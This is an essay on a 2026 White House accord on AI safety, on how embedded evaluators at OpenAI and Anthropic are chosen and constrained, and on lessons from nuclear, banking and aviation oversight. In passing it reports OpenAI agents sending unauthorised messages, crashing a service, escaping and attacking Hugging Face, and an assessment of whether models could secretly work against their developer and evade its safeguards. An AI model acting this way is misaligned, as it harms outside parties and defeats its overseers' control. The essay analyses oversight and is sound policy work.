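President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

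1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
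4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Controls that run during training are better than a review held just before launch, but the accord does badly on the four conditions. It gives the auditor no standing access and no right to particular records, so each company can decide what its auditor sees. The auditor reports to the board committee, whose members are independent of management but still owe duties to the company. If a finding is unwelcome, none of the layers protects the auditor from losing the contract or an employee from losing their job.

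The accord also places no government official inside a company. Employees fill the first two layers, a contractor the third and directors the fourth. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them.

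Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows that Congress or regulators might one day make the layers compulsory.

Since then the government has mostly organised itself and set deadlines. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the signatories (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January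 2027. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by then, according to the White House wording quoted by CNA. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. Early criticism could improve the standards, but an auditor who helps write them shouldn't later judge whether they are good enough.

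Trump has also said he might set up a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who might sit on it.

### The first assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised the same.

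Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture six days later. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the reported budget of CAISSI, the government's testing centre.

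On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, so it appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

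OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November and said the agreements also supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on the terms that the blogger thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
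| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying models' internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful investigations, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them. But the assessors have much less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale as saying that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother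 Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its terms are good. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that, so readers will know that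 something is missing.

Protection from dismissal is the weakest point. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, even justified dismissals could leave assessors less well informed.

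### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

For decades, American nuclear power plants have given government inspectors the kind of access that Altman promised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at the plants since the late 1970s. It normally keeps at least two at each of more than 50 sites and limits each inspector to seven years at one plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

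The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors can't shut a reactor themselves, but the agency can issue an order that takes effect at once. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after a report that operators were sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed shut for more than two years. Two inspectors can't watch every night shift, so the NRC also depends on workers who feel safe talking to it. Federal law forbids plant owners from punishing workers who do.

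The system failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked on site. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the damage, but that its inspections and assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information.

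The NRC, which employs the resident inspectors, had also drafted an order in late 2001 that would have shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the owner keep running the plant until February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

### Examiners inside large banks

American bank regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. In early 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners assigned to JPMorgan Chase. They did not stop the "London Whale" trades, which lost the bank at least $6.2 billion.

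A Senate investigation in 2013 found that the portfolio tripled in size within three months and broke the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in four months. Some of those breaches appeared in routine reports to the OCC, but examiners did not follow up. The bank also omitted important information about the portfolio from what it gave the OCC, which grasped the scale of the problem only after press reports. The OCC had many examiners on site, but they were of little use when they didn't know which part of the bank to look at.

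Examiners can also see a problem without forcing the bank to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, immediately if necessary, but they usually begin with private requests. Banks aren't allowed to publish these findings, so customers and investors can't press them to fix the problems.

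### Manufacturers' employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new designs. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise it could hardly afford to hire. Delegation can also be compatible with safety, since no passenger died in an accident on a large US airline in the nine years before April 2018.

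Then two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency.

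In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing paid and promoted them, but their duty was to the FAA. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work and banned managers from interfering with them.

The three systems differ on the points that matter most for AI:

| | Nuclear residents | Bank examiners | Boeing's authorised employees |
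|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | At most seven years at one plant | Lead examiner generally moves after about five years | None required |
| Pay | Government salary, which fees from plant owners largely fund | Regulator's salary, which fees from banks largely fund | Boeing salary |
| Secrecy | Most inspection reports are public, but security details are not | Findings and ratings are confidential | Design and test data are mostly confidential |
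| Power to stop work | NRC can order a shutdown | Regulators can order a bank to stop a practice | Employees can withhold an approval, and the FAA can ground aircraft |

The accord's internal teams resemble Boeing's authorised employees, except that no regulator approves or oversees them. Its external auditors resemble accountants whom a company hires, and the accord has no equivalent of a resident inspector.

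### How a company captures its overseers

A firm usually starts to capture its reviewers through its control over access. An outside group can study frontier models from the inside only if a developer lets it in, and the developer may not invite it back after a harsh report. OpenAI negotiates each assessment separately, so it could narrow a critical assessor's scope next time without breaking an agreement. There is no evidence that it has done this, but the assessors surely know that it could.

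Career prospects also influence evaluators, but more slowly. Developers want to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, and many evaluators have worked for developers or expect to. US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for one year after leaving the regulator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". An assessment organisation also has a reason to be agreeable to a developer that might buy it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned it down.

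Daily contact with a company can also change overseers' judgement without any promise of a job. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, quoted an employee who had seen capture set in within three weeks. Three years later the bank dismissed Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, after seven months. Segarra alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. So an overseer may need protection from her own employer even if the company she oversees can't fire her.

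A shortage of experts makes these problems worse. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on three people, who had six days on site. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the AI agents that helped them were often wrong or overconfident. Strict rules on independence would further reduce the number of available evaluators, at least until more people train for the work.

The easiest problem to fix is that the company chooses its own auditor, and there is good evidence that fixing this helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors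 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A judgment about an AI model's safety is also harder to check than a chimney reading, because a second inspector can measure the chimney's true value, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe. But the signatories of the accord could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

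Outside overseers could be captured too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. No evidence connects the gift to the treatment of OpenAI, but if the White House alone picked the auditors, critics could suspect it of favouring donors and punishing companies it dislikes.

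### Embedding with protections

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that it provides earlier and better information. A resident evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the agents' unauthorised messages in May 2026 with the service they crashed in July, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company's own staff missed the connection, so an evaluator might have missed it too. Still, someone who already knew the systems would have been better placed than investigators who arrived afterwards.

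Embedding can also reduce the risk of theft, because the weights stay with the developer. OpenAI requires its assessors to work in a secure environment on its site. However, an evaluator who moves between developers would know the secrets of several, and so would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Vetting evaluators and banning them from taking technical material off site would help, and neither measure requires letting the developer choose whom the evaluator interviews.

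As under the nuclear rule, overseers should have an employee's access by default, with any exception in writing. METR made a similar proposal in October, asking for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length up to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. The assessments at OpenAI, which last weeks or months, look closer to the bottom of that scale than the top. Short pilots are a reasonable start, but a team that leaves after six weeks will miss later changes.

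Employees need a written right to speak to the evaluator in private, with a ban on retaliation like the one at nuclear plants. Evaluators should probably rotate much sooner than the NRC's seven years, because working habits and technology at AI companies change quickly. Two years might be long enough to learn how a company works. Moving evaluators between companies would also help them recognise when one developer's safety practice is unusually weak.

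Reports should go to the board and, at the same time, to a public body such as CAISSI. The government's own testers could also send a resident, which would give them access to models long before release. Publication is a useful check on both the company and the officials. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is fair for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a fixed limit on that time would prevent a company from delaying an embarrassing finding forever.

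The power to stop work is the hardest part to transfer from older industries. The NRC can take days to decide on a shutdown, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two days after they escaped. A resident could have the right to pause a single training run or test for, say, 72 hours. The work would then restart unless a public authority upheld the pause in writing. The developer would lose some computing time, but nobody would lose access to a product they use. Withholding or withdrawing a released model affects far more people, and one evaluator shouldn't be able to make that decision.
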